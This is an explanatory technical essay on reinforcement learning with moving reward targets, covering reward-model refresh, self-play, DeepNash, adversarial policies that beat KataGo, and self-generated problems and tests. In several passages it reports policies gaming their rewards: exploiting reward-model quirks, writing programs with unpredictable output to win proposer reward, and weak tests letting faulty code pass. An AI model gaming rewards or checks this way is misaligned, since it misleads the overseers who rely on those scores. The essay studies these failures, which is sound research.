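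The Dynalize method changes the target during training. From time to time, a language model reads a sample of the policy's answers, looks for unwanted patterns that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for them. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. Training could continue for longer, and the final models did better on external tests.

Under Dynalize, the same answer can receive a lower reward late in training than it did early on because the policy has changed. The target is therefore model-dependent, yet it works better than the fixed one because it lowers the scores of habits that the policy has learned to exploit. A live judge that drifts towards approving everything instead raises the scores of whatever the policy already does.

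### Refreshing the reward model with new human labels

Developers can correct a reward model in a similar way by asking people to rate the policy's latest answers and retraining the model on their ratings. This also changes the reward r, but it brings r closer to the human standard h, which can stay the same throughout.

Suppose that in the original training data, replies ending with a phrase of praise happened to be better. The reward model learns to score such replies 0.8, although people score them only 0.5. Both score plain replies 0.6.

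| Stage | Reward model's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Start: plain replies | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After training: every reply ends with praise | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Same replies, refreshed reward model | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After more training: plain replies again | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The measured reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 when the developers refresh the reward model, even though the policy has not changed. The refresh lets the policy recover, because plain replies now get higher rewards than replies with praise. Someone looking only at the reward curve might wrongly think that the refresh had damaged training.

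The Meta project that released 15 versions of a social chatbot offers some support for refreshing the reward model. Adding newer conversations to the training data improved the reward model's predictions even on older conversations, so the new labels seem to have corrected errors instead of replacing one standard with another. But this doesn't show how much a policy gained from training on the refreshed reward model.

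Retraining the reward model once may not be enough, because the new model is then frozen too. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model on the bad habits they had discovered, but adding penalties during training still improved the results. Repeated retraining also uses more resources, which was one of DeepSeek's objections to reward models.

New labels can correct only the errors that raters notice, so refreshing the judge would not help with invented references that nobody checks. If the raters are long-time users of the chatbot, it may have influenced their judgment, and retraining on their ratings would build that influence into the reward.

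## Do fixed game rules give self-play a fixed target?

The result of a finished chess game is a fixed target. But self-play trains a strategy, and how well a strategy does depends on the opponent, which is the model itself. Let u(s, s′) be the average result for strategy s against strategy s′. The rules determine this number for every pair of strategies. The reward for playing s against the current model is

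R_θ(s) = u(s, π_θ),

which changes with the weights θ. An opening trap may win most games early in training and lose most of them once the model has learned the reply. Self-play therefore combines a fixed rule for scoring games with a model-dependent target for strategies.

### Results against oneself

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss, and symmetric if both players have the same options. (Chess is symmetric if each player has the white pieces half the time.) In a game that is both, u(s, s′) = −u(s′, s), where u(s, s′) is the average result for strategy s against strategy s′. When the model plays itself, both strategies are π, so u(π, π) = −u(π, π). The average result must therefore be zero, however well the model plays.

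The loop can still learn, because each update treats the opponent as constant. In the earlier formula for a reward that depends on the weights, dJ/dt = ‖g‖² + E[dR/dt], the first term is the player's improvement and the second is the effect of the opponent's improvement. Since J is always zero, the second term must equal −‖g‖², so the opponent acts like a judge that becomes stricter exactly as fast as the player improves.

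Measuring progress in self-play requires opponents other than the current player, as in DeepMind's ratings of AlphaGo Zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes self-play as mastering a series of objectives instead of optimising one chosen in advance. The gains add up if the game is transitive, meaning that a version that beats its predecessor also beats every earlier version.

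### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive. In self-play, a model that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, yet after three updates the model is back where it began. This cycle would be impossible if each update had to raise a fixed reward.

Smaller steps don't stop the model from circling. Let r, p and s be the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Against this mix, rock scores s − p on average, paper scores r − s, and scissors scores p − r. If each probability grows at a percentage rate equal to its move's average score, the product r × p × s never changes. A model that starts at 50%, 30% and 20% has a product of 0.030, so it can never reach the equal mix, whose product is 0.037, and circles around it for ever.

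The rules do single out one strategy. The three moves' earnings against a mix add up to zero, so unless all of them are zero, at least one is positive and an opponent can profit by playing that move. They are all zero only when the mix plays each move one third of the time. This is the minimax strategy, the one with the best worst-case result. A strategy's exploitability, max_s u(s, π), is the amount a perfect opponent could win from it. For the 50–30–20 mix it is 0.3, because paper earns 0.5 − 0.2. Exploitability is a fixed function of the policy, so it would be an ideal measure of progress, but nobody can compute it exactly for a game as large as Go.

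### Averaging over past opponents

In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player plays the best reply to the other's average play so far. Julia Robinson proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach the set of Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

If both players open with rock and repeat their last move when two moves are equally good, they play rock once, paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. After five of these runs, or 31 rounds, the exploitability of their average play is 5/31, or about 0.16. After 100 runs, or 14,851 rounds, it is below 0.007. But in the hundredth run they play the same move 297 times in a row, so their current strategy is still as easy to beat as at the start.

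The method works because each new round is a smaller share of the average, so the opponent that the player responds to changes more and more slowly. The slowly updated teacher in Co-rewarding relied on a similar delay. This delay also slows convergence. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, construct games in which it shrinks only as t^(−1/k), for any whole number k ≥ 2. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds in their game with 20 moves and 256 times as many in their game with 76 moves.

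Moon (2026) proves in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* that in some games with many equilibria, even the average strategy keeps moving among them. This doesn't hurt the player's results, because every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game has the same value.

### Making the current strategy settle

An average over thousands of past neural networks is awkward to store and play, so researchers have looked for ways to make the latest network settle. DeepMind did this for Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. Hidden information makes bluffing worthwhile, so a good strategy has to be partly random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the program, DeepNash. It repeats three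 steps:

1. Choose a reference policy and change the rewards so that each player pays a penalty for departing from it.
2. Train by self-play on the changed game until the policy settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference.

If a player chooses action a and its opponent chooses b, the player's changed reward is

r − η log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) + η log(π_opp(b)/π_ref,opp(b)),

where r is the ordinary reward and η is the strength of the penalty. The last term pays the opponent's penalty to the player, which keeps the game zero-sum.

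In idealised training, the changed game has exactly one stable point, and a measure of the policy's distance from that point keeps falling until the policy reaches it. Cycles are therefore impossible, as they are for a fixed target, where J can only rise. The stable points of successive rounds then approach a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, a coin-guessing game whose equilibrium is to show heads half the time. Starting from a reference of 99.9% heads with η = 0.2, the first round settles at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other, and later rounds move closer to 50%.

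Perolat and colleagues note that the changed reward depends on the policy. DeepNash thus makes the loop settle by making its reward more model-dependent, so stability doesn't simply depend on whether the reward is fixed. The proof covers only the idealised process. For a neural network playing Stratego, the evidence comes from matches, including 50 ranked games against expert humans, of which DeepNash won 42.

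Ataraxos, a later Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), uses a variation on this approach, with strong regularisation (penalties of this general kind) early in self-play and weaker regularisation later. Plain self-play can also work well despite the risk of cycles. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a model on wins and losses alone in a strategy game with hidden information, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the model's weights consistently played better than the latest weights. This resembles fictitious play, but fictitious play averages strategies rather than weights, so Robinson's guarantee doesn't apply.

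### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero generalised AlphaGo Zero, the program in which the fixed-target argument has its roots, to chess and shogi. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a loop with four steps:

1. A neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the final result, v.
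2. A search explores possible continuations, guided by p and v. The share of its visits that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program picks moves for both sides from π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring v closer to z and p closer to π, and the updated network plays the next games.

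The network's weights change to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the weights small.

Only the win condition is fixed. As in AlphaGo Zero, the target for the move probabilities p comes from a search that uses the current network, so it changes as the network does. The target for the value v also moves, because it is the result of a game in which the current network plays both sides. Suppose a position is winning but needs exact play. An early network might win from it as often as it loses, so the average target is 0. If a later network always wins from it, the target is 1, even though the rules haven't changed.

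The target usually moves in a good direction because the search corrects the network. If the network favours a move that loses the queen three moves later, the search reaches positions with poor values and shifts its visits to other moves. The network then learns to suggest those moves without needing the search to find them, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaGo Zero added a safeguard: a new network had to beat the best previous one by a set margin before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights.

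Chess also lacks the hidden or simultaneous choices that make rock-paper-scissors cycle. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states that self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games where both players see everything. We can see one reason by working backwards. The rules settle the value of a position one move from checkmate, whatever the opponent's style. Once the network has learned the values of such positions, the targets for positions one move earlier stop changing too, and so on back to the opening. This reasoning assumes that training covers every position that matters.

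AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about 300,000. In 100-game matches, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Self-play programs are trained to beat themselves, so strong ones had seemed likely to be hard to exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training attackers only against a frozen copy of it. The attackers therefore had a fixed opponent, unlike a program in self-play.

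The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is more than enough for superhuman play. At 10 million positions per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it lost the ring. More search reduced the attacker's win rate, but a search that relies on the network's value estimates can repeat the network's errors.

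The attacker used 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so Go contains a rock-paper-scissors cycle even at superhuman strength. The weakness was simple enough that one of the researchers, an expert player, learned to exploit it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

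KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning but recovered with further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One trained KataGo over nine rounds against ever newer attackers. The other replaced its convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

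| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, further attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
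| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The attackers differed in method and training time, so the rates don't form a trend. The defences did make attacks harder. One newly trained attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions per move, but only 4% at 4,096. Each defence worked well against the attacks the program had trained on, but failed against new variants of the same ring.

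Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the vulnerability, because playing an opponent with identical habits gives little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents or using methods like DeepNash's, but did not test either on Go. Their experiments appear to be the latest published test of defences as of December 2026, and none of those defences stopped a newly trained attacker.

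The rules of Go correctly record a loss each time KataGo loses a game because its ring of stones is captured, so the scoring did not cause this weakness. Ordinary self-play probably produced too few such games for KataGo to learn from. A correct and fixed win condition kept training stable and produced superhuman play, but it could not expose the model to kinds of opponents that were missing from self-play.

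### Shared interests and more players

If the players' interests overlap, several outcomes can be stable. Suppose two drivers each choose a side of the road, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the current model drives on the left with probability q, choosing left scores q on average and choosing right scores 1 − q, so training favours whichever side is already more common. The model's average score, q² + (1 − q)², is lowest at q = 1/2 and rises to 1 at q = 0 and q = 1, just as the majority-vote reward rose towards whichever answer was more common.

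Here, unlike in arithmetic, both conventions are correct. The score also rises as the model learns, so it measures progress within one run. But two models from separate runs may each score 1 with their own copies and 0 with each other. This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy for one player is a best reply to any equilibrium strategy for the other.

Training can also settle on a worse convention. If matching on the right is worth 2 instead of 1, "right" earns 2(1 − q), which beats "left" only while q is below 2/3. A model that starts at 70% left will therefore settle on the left, where no driver can gain by switching alone. Moon notes that fictitious play reaches equilibrium in games of identical interests, but the equilibrium it reaches may not be the best one.

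When players' interests only partly conflict, play may not settle at all. Abernethy and colleagues point out that outside two-player zero-sum games, even the averages in fictitious play don't always approach an equilibrium. Three-player zero-sum games can have the same problem, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and loses whatever the other two gain. The first two players still face the same game as before.

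### SpyRL: fixed rules, moving voters

SpyRL uses the rules of a party game to train models on tasks that have no answer key, such as writing stories. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) have five copies of a model do the same task. Four get the full material, while the fifth, the spy, gets a version with part missing. Each copy then reads all five results and votes on which one the spy wrote.

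A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The program that assigned the roles knows who the spy is, so this target is fixed and external. The writers' rewards depend on the votes. If m is the number of votes that a player receives, m̄ the average among the four non-spies, and β and λ are positive constants, then

spy: −β(m_spy − m̄)
non-spy j: (β/4)(m_spy − m̄) − λ(m_j − m̄).

With β = λ = 1, if the spy gets three votes and one non-spy gets two, the spy earns −2.5, that non-spy earns −0.875, and the other three players earn 1.125 each. The rewards always add up to zero, so the writers' average reward stays at zero whether or not their writing improves.

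Wang, Shi and colleagues call these rewards "self-verifiable" because fixed rules turn votes into points. But the same story can earn a different reward once the voters have learned to look for something else, so the writers' target is model-dependent. Freezing the voters would not make the target fully fixed, because they compare each story with four others that the current model wrote.

The researchers tested several versions on mathematics, where the players wrote and solved problems based on a text. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured its accuracy on MATH-500.

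| What trained | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 68.2% |
| Writers and voters at the same time | 53.1% |
| Voters only | 69.2% |
| Writers only, with frozen voters | 72.3% |
| Writers and voters in alternation | 79.5% |

Training the writers against frozen voters gave a modest gain that had mostly levelled off by step 40 of 100. Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to the writers outgrowing the voters' ability to tell good work from bad. Training both at once did much worse than not training at all, perhaps because poor votes made the writing worse, which gave the voters less to learn from. In the alternating version, the voters train until they find the spy about 90% of the time, then stay frozen while the writers train until the voters' error rate reaches 40%. The judge therefore changes only between the writers' training phases, and each time it is retrained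 against a fixed fact, the spy's identity. When the researchers removed the spy, and so the fixed fact, accuracy reached only 71.6%.

Finding the spy differs from judging quality, but in a check on 100 games for each of two writing tasks, texts that drew more votes also ranked lower with GPT-4o as an outside judge. This is partly because the voters' instructions for stories list shallow plots and a lack of creativity as signs of a spy. In a more independent test, ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model had written them. They preferred the SpyRL model's stories to the starting model's in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on another.

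## What if the model also writes the problems or the tests?

People have written a limited number of good problems, and the easy ones become less useful as the model improves, so some systems have the model write its own. The program that checks the answers can stay fixed, but the mix of problems then depends on the model's weights.

### How Absolute Zero works

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in two roles: a proposer that writes problems and a solver that answers them. Each problem is based on a Python program, an input and the resulting output. In the two simplest types of problem, the solver sees the program and has to work out either the output or an input that would produce it. One round has five steps:

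1. The proposer sees a few earlier problems and writes a new program and input.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, returns nothing, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The output from Python becomes the answer key.
4. The solver attempts the problem several times, and Python checks each answer.
5. The rewards for both roles update the same weights.

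The solver gets 1 for a right answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer gets 1 − s, where s is the solver's average success rate on the problem, but it gets 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. For example, the proposer gets 0.75 for a problem that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight. The proposer's reward is highest for problems that the solver almost never solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

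Python computes the solver's target, so it is fixed. The proposer's target is model-dependent, like the value of an opening trap in self-play. A problem that earns the proposer a reward of 0.75 today will earn nothing once the solver always gets it right.

Training began with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model improved from 40.2% to 50.4% on the combined average of coding and mathematics tests. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had trained only on code.

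### A fixed answer key and a moving average

Let q_θ(x) be the share of training problems that are problem x, and a_θ(x) the solver's chance of answering it correctly. The solver's expected reward, counting 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, is

J(θ) = Σ_x q_θ(x) a_θ(x).

After a small update, J changes by about

Σ_x q_θ(x) Δa(x) + Σ_x a_θ(x) Δq(x).

The first sum is the effect of the solver getting better or worse at the same problems, and the second is the effect of a different mix of problems. The proof that J cannot fall assumed a fixed mix, which makes the second sum zero.

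Suppose a solver gets 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones right, and the proposer writes equal numbers of each. Its average success rate is 60%. Later the solver gets 95% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones right, but 80% of the problems are now hard, so the average is 59%. The measured reward has fallen even though the solver has improved on both kinds. If the solver had learned nothing and the proposer had made 90% of the problems easy, the average would have risen to 84%.

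A fixed answer key stops the solver from earning rewards by giving every problem the same answer, but the proposer could make that strategy work again by writing only problems with that answer. Absolute Zero discourages this by giving the proposer no reward for problems that the solver always gets right.

### Filtering the problems

In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), Pu, Weng and colleagues tested which parts of such a loop keep it stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to write Python programs and predict the programs' printed output, and varied three things.

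The first was the solver's reward. Execution reward gives 1 for matching Python's output. Agreement reward gives each answer the fraction of the 16 answers to that problem that match it. If 12 of the 16 answers are "7", each of those 12 earns 0.75, whether or not 7 is right. The second was the proposer's reward, which was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Pu and colleagues measured success against either Python's output or the output the proposer itself had supplied. The third was a filter that admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, every readable program entered the training set.

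A repeat of the experiment used a twin task, a tiny language with 15 operations on whole numbers. The model had not seen the language before, and every valid expression in it has exactly one answer.

| Filter | Proposer scored against | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python task | Accuracy, twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Python or interpreter | Execution | 0.71 | 0.61 |
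| On | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Execution | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Its own claim | Execution | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Python or interpreter | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Its own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, all three filtered runs learned and all four unfiltered runs collapsed. In the unfiltered runs with agreement reward, it took only about 200 steps for the solver's answers to a problem to almost always agree with one another and almost always be wrong.

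The unfiltered runs with execution reward failed differently. The training set filled with programs whose output varied for reasons unrelated to their logic. For example, Python may print a set of three words in a different order each time the program runs. If one execution supplies the answer key and all orders are equally likely, even a perfect solver will match it only one time in six.

Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to such uninformative rewards. That explains why the solver didn't learn, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to almost zero. The proposer's reward may have contributed. In their formula, the proposer earns the full reward of 1 for a problem that the solver never gets right, whereas in Absolute Zero it earns nothing for such a problem. Without a filter, the proposer can easily earn the full reward by writing a program with an unpredictable output.

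They then let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter, using agreement reward and a proposer scored against its own claims. With 5% let through, the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 with 20% let through, but fell to 0.004 with 40%. Even then, the average over a broader set of tests was slightly above its starting level, so the collapse was not visible in that average.

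In another run, Pu and colleagues applied the strict filter for 150 steps and then let in 5%. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 when the filter stayed strict throughout. Letting in 5% from the start had barely reduced accuracy. Either the timing matters or single runs vary a great deal.

The model eventually stopped improving, even with the strict filter. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training set. When both roles received execution reward, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps while new problems were arriving, then more slowly from old ones until about step 440, when progress stopped.

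### Does the filter matter more than the reward?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough to keep training stable whatever the reward, and that no reward they tested is enough without it. But the filter is a fixed external check, because Python runs each program and compares the two outputs. The successful runs with agreement reward therefore still depended on a check outside the model, though it was used to choose the questions rather than to mark the answers.

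On the Python task, the filter and the execution reward also can't be cleanly separated. A program whose output varies has no single right answer, so removing the filter worsens the choice of problems and also makes the answer key less reliable.

The twin task avoids this difficulty because every valid expression has one answer. In its unfiltered runs, accuracy stayed near its starting level with execution reward but fell well below it with agreement reward. The reward caused this difference, which contradicts the general claim that no reward is enough. However, stable accuracy does not show that the model learned. Each score comes from 150 problems, so its standard error is about 4 percentage points, and scores of 0.50 and 0.58 are hard to distinguish from 0.53.

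The good results for agreement reward with a filter are harder to explain. The filter doesn't use the solver's answers, so a solver that gave one answer to everything would still earn full agreement. The programs that passed the filter may have been easy enough for the most common answer to be right, as with the easiest third of DAPO, where live majority votes kept working. The runs may also have been too short to show a collapse, since they lasted at most 700 steps and He and colleagues' most stable majority-vote run took about 1,000 to collapse.

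Pu and colleagues also report what they call the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". Without the filter, the solver trained on agreement collapsed faster when the proposer was scored against Python than against its own claims. They suggest that the better-informed proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver could reach a false consensus sooner. Results on the twin task give this explanation little support, because the run with the better-informed proposer ended with higher accuracy there, 0.38 against 0.18.

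### Majority labels on harder and harder problems

Most subjects have no equivalent of Python to supply an answer key. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used majority votes instead. They made two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics problems and a solver. In each round, they first trained the challenger against a frozen solver. The challenger's main reward was

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

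where p is the share of the solver's ten answers that match the most common one. This is highest when half the answers agree. The challenger then wrote 8,000 problems, and the system kept those on which between three and seven answers agreed. The solver trained on these with the majority answers as labels.

The labels stay fixed while the solver trains, but the next round uses new problems and new votes. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the labels on 200 problems from each of the first three rounds, and Google's Gemini for a separate check over four rounds. They also tested using one model for both roles.

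| Round | Mathematics score | Labels correct, GPT-4o | Labels correct, Gemini | Score with one shared model | Labels correct with one shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5% | – | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The starting model scored 42.6%, so most of the gain came in the first round. The two checkers differ by 8 to 14 points on how many labels were right, but both show that number falling steadily.

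In the majority-vote loops on human-written problems, training reinforced the solver's early preferences, right or wrong. In R-Zero, labels can also get worse because the problems get harder. If the majority is right on 90% of easy problems and 50% of hard ones, changing the mix from 80% easy to 80% hard lowers label accuracy from 82% to 58%, even if the solver stays the same. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the round 1 solver was right on 59% of round 1 problems but only 47% of round 3 problems. The challenger's reward encourages this because it favors problems that split the solver's answers, and the majority is less reliable on those. Ambiguous problems can also split the answers.

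Accuracy also fell in similar loops. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites VisPlay, in which a model writes questions about images. VisPlay's label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. In *AERO* (2026), the accuracy of majority votes on the model's own problems fell to 35% by the fifth round.

When performance falls depends on more than the share of wrong labels. R-Zero's smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after round 1, when 71% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model in the table was still improving in round 3, when fewer than half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model only on material it wrote itself also makes its output less varied and amplifies its biases.

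### Taking questions from documents

A model can also base its questions on text it didn't write. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a single model again plays both roles, but the challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, writes a question, and takes the answer from the passage, which the solver can't see.

One passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's distance from the Sun. At step 50, the challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. By step 480, it was describing an alien moon that exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asking how far away the star was. The passage still stated the answer, 149,600,000 km, but the solver had to derive it from the other figures.

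This answer key is only partly external. The document is fixed, but the current model writes the question and extracts the answer, so it can misread the passage or write a question that the answer doesn't fit. The key doesn't come from a vote among the solver's answers, though, so the solver can't get a wrong answer marked correct by repeating it.

Liu and colleagues measured the challenger's and the solver's progress separately by testing each against a saved copy of the other. The step-200 solver solved 55% of problems from the step-200 challenger but only 35% of those from later challengers, so the problems had become harder. Later solvers raised the success rate on the step-200 challenger's problems from 55% to 85%, so the solver had improved too. The average reward during training could not have shown that improvement.

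With the documents, the model averaged 43.9% on a set of mathematics and general reasoning tests, compared with 40.7% without them. The choice of problems mattered about as much. Liu and colleagues kept the documents and the solver's reward fixed and tried four rewards for the challenger. The final average ranged from 40.7% with Absolute Zero's rule to 44.9% with their own rule, under which the challenger's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. This supports Pu and colleagues' view that research on these loops should pay more attention to which problems enter training.

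Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on four models. The two methods' final scores were within 1.5 points of each other on every model, so Absolute Zero's fixed answer key gave it no large advantage in these runs. But R-Zero trained on mathematics and Absolute Zero on code, and a final score is weak evidence of whether a longer run would collapse.

### Proving the majority answer

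A fixed check can also filter the answers that a model proposes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fixed set of 7,500 human-written mathematics problems. The model answers each problem eight times. Software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, compares the translation with the original, and searches for a proof. If it finds a proof, every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1.

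If Lean can't prove the most common answer, the system slightly penalises it and sets the others' rewards according to their popularity. In the 17 × 24 example, four answers were 398, three were 408 and one was 418. Lean can't prove that 398 is right, so with Chen and colleagues' settings each 398 gets −0.0025, each 408 gets 0.086 and the 418 gets −0.25. These rewards add up to zero. The second most popular answer gets the highest reward without proof that it is right, but if 408 later wins the vote, Lean can confirm it.

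Chen and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives, using the average score on nine tests.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |
| Proof filter, other answers rewarded if no proof | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Proof filter, no reward if no proof | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
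| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Proof filter, majority rewarded even if no proof | 28.3% | 30.6% | 34.2% |

The full method matched training with true answers on all three models, even though 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Most of these wrong answers came from errors before the proof stage, such as faulty translations.

If the majority answer in the last row earns 1 with or without a proof, the reward is identical to an ordinary majority vote. Yet the last row and the majority-vote row differ by 7 points for Qwen2.5-7B, so something other than the stated reward must have caused the gap, perhaps chance or a difference in the settings. Chen and colleagues take the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but this unexplained gap calls for caution. The close match with true answers may also be partly luck.

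Outside checks can help even when they cover only some of the problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they picked them at random.

### When the model writes the tests

A unit test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should give. A model that writes both can leave out an important input, as in the earlier sorting example, so that a faulty program passes. It can also get the expected output wrong, so that a correct program fails. For example, if the model wrongly removes duplicates from the expected output of a sorting test, the test will reward programs that make the same mistake.

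The target is fixed if engineers store the tests before training, but model-dependent if the model keeps rewriting them. It is also hard to design a reward for writing tests. A model that is rewarded when programs pass can write trivial tests, while one that is rewarded when programs fail can write tests that require impossible outputs. To reward good tests, the system needs some independent way to tell which programs are correct.

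Absolute Zero's third type of problem deals with this by training one model as both coder and tester. The system gives the model a program that has already passed its checks, and the model writes test inputs and a short description. Python runs the program on the inputs to get the expected outputs. The model is then given the description and half of the input–output pairs, and has to write a program that also produces the right outputs for the hidden half. As tester, the model gets a higher reward when the coder succeeds less often, but no reward if the coder never succeeds.

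The tester therefore chooses only the inputs, and Python computes the outputs. The tester can write tests that are too easy or miss important cases, but it can't mark a correct output as wrong, because "correct" means matching the stored program, which the model also wrote. If that program deletes duplicates but the description only says "sort the list", a coder who follows the description will fail. Zhao and colleagues place no restrictions on the description.

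Real programming tasks have a purpose that a stored program may not capture, and model-written tests have a poor record on such tasks. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model wrote new tests to close loopholes in coding tasks. In 61.9% of cases, the tests wrongly rejected the reference solution. The same audit found that a repair procedure did much better when it had to run its changes in a software container before accepting them, fixing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks.

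## Can a loop with a moving target still settle on a good answer?

Some loops with model-dependent targets kept improving, including DeepNash and the alternating version of SpyRL, while many majority-vote loops collapsed. Performative prediction, a theory of models that change their own future training data, gives conditions under which such a loop settles.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. If the bank charges high interest to applicants it considers risky, the higher payments make them more likely to default. A new model trained on the bank's records then learns partly from outcomes that the old model's predictions helped to cause.

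Let D(θ) be the distribution of data after a model with weights θ goes into use, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the model's loss, or error, on a data point z. Each round of retraining picks the weights θ′ that minimise

E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

At a stable point, this step changes nothing because no other model would fit the data the current model produces any better. In a self-training loop, the data include the rewards, so a majority-vote label is part of D(θ).

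### When retraining converges

Whether retraining converges depends on three numbers:

- **Sensitivity, ε,** limits how far the data move when the model does. If the weights change by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
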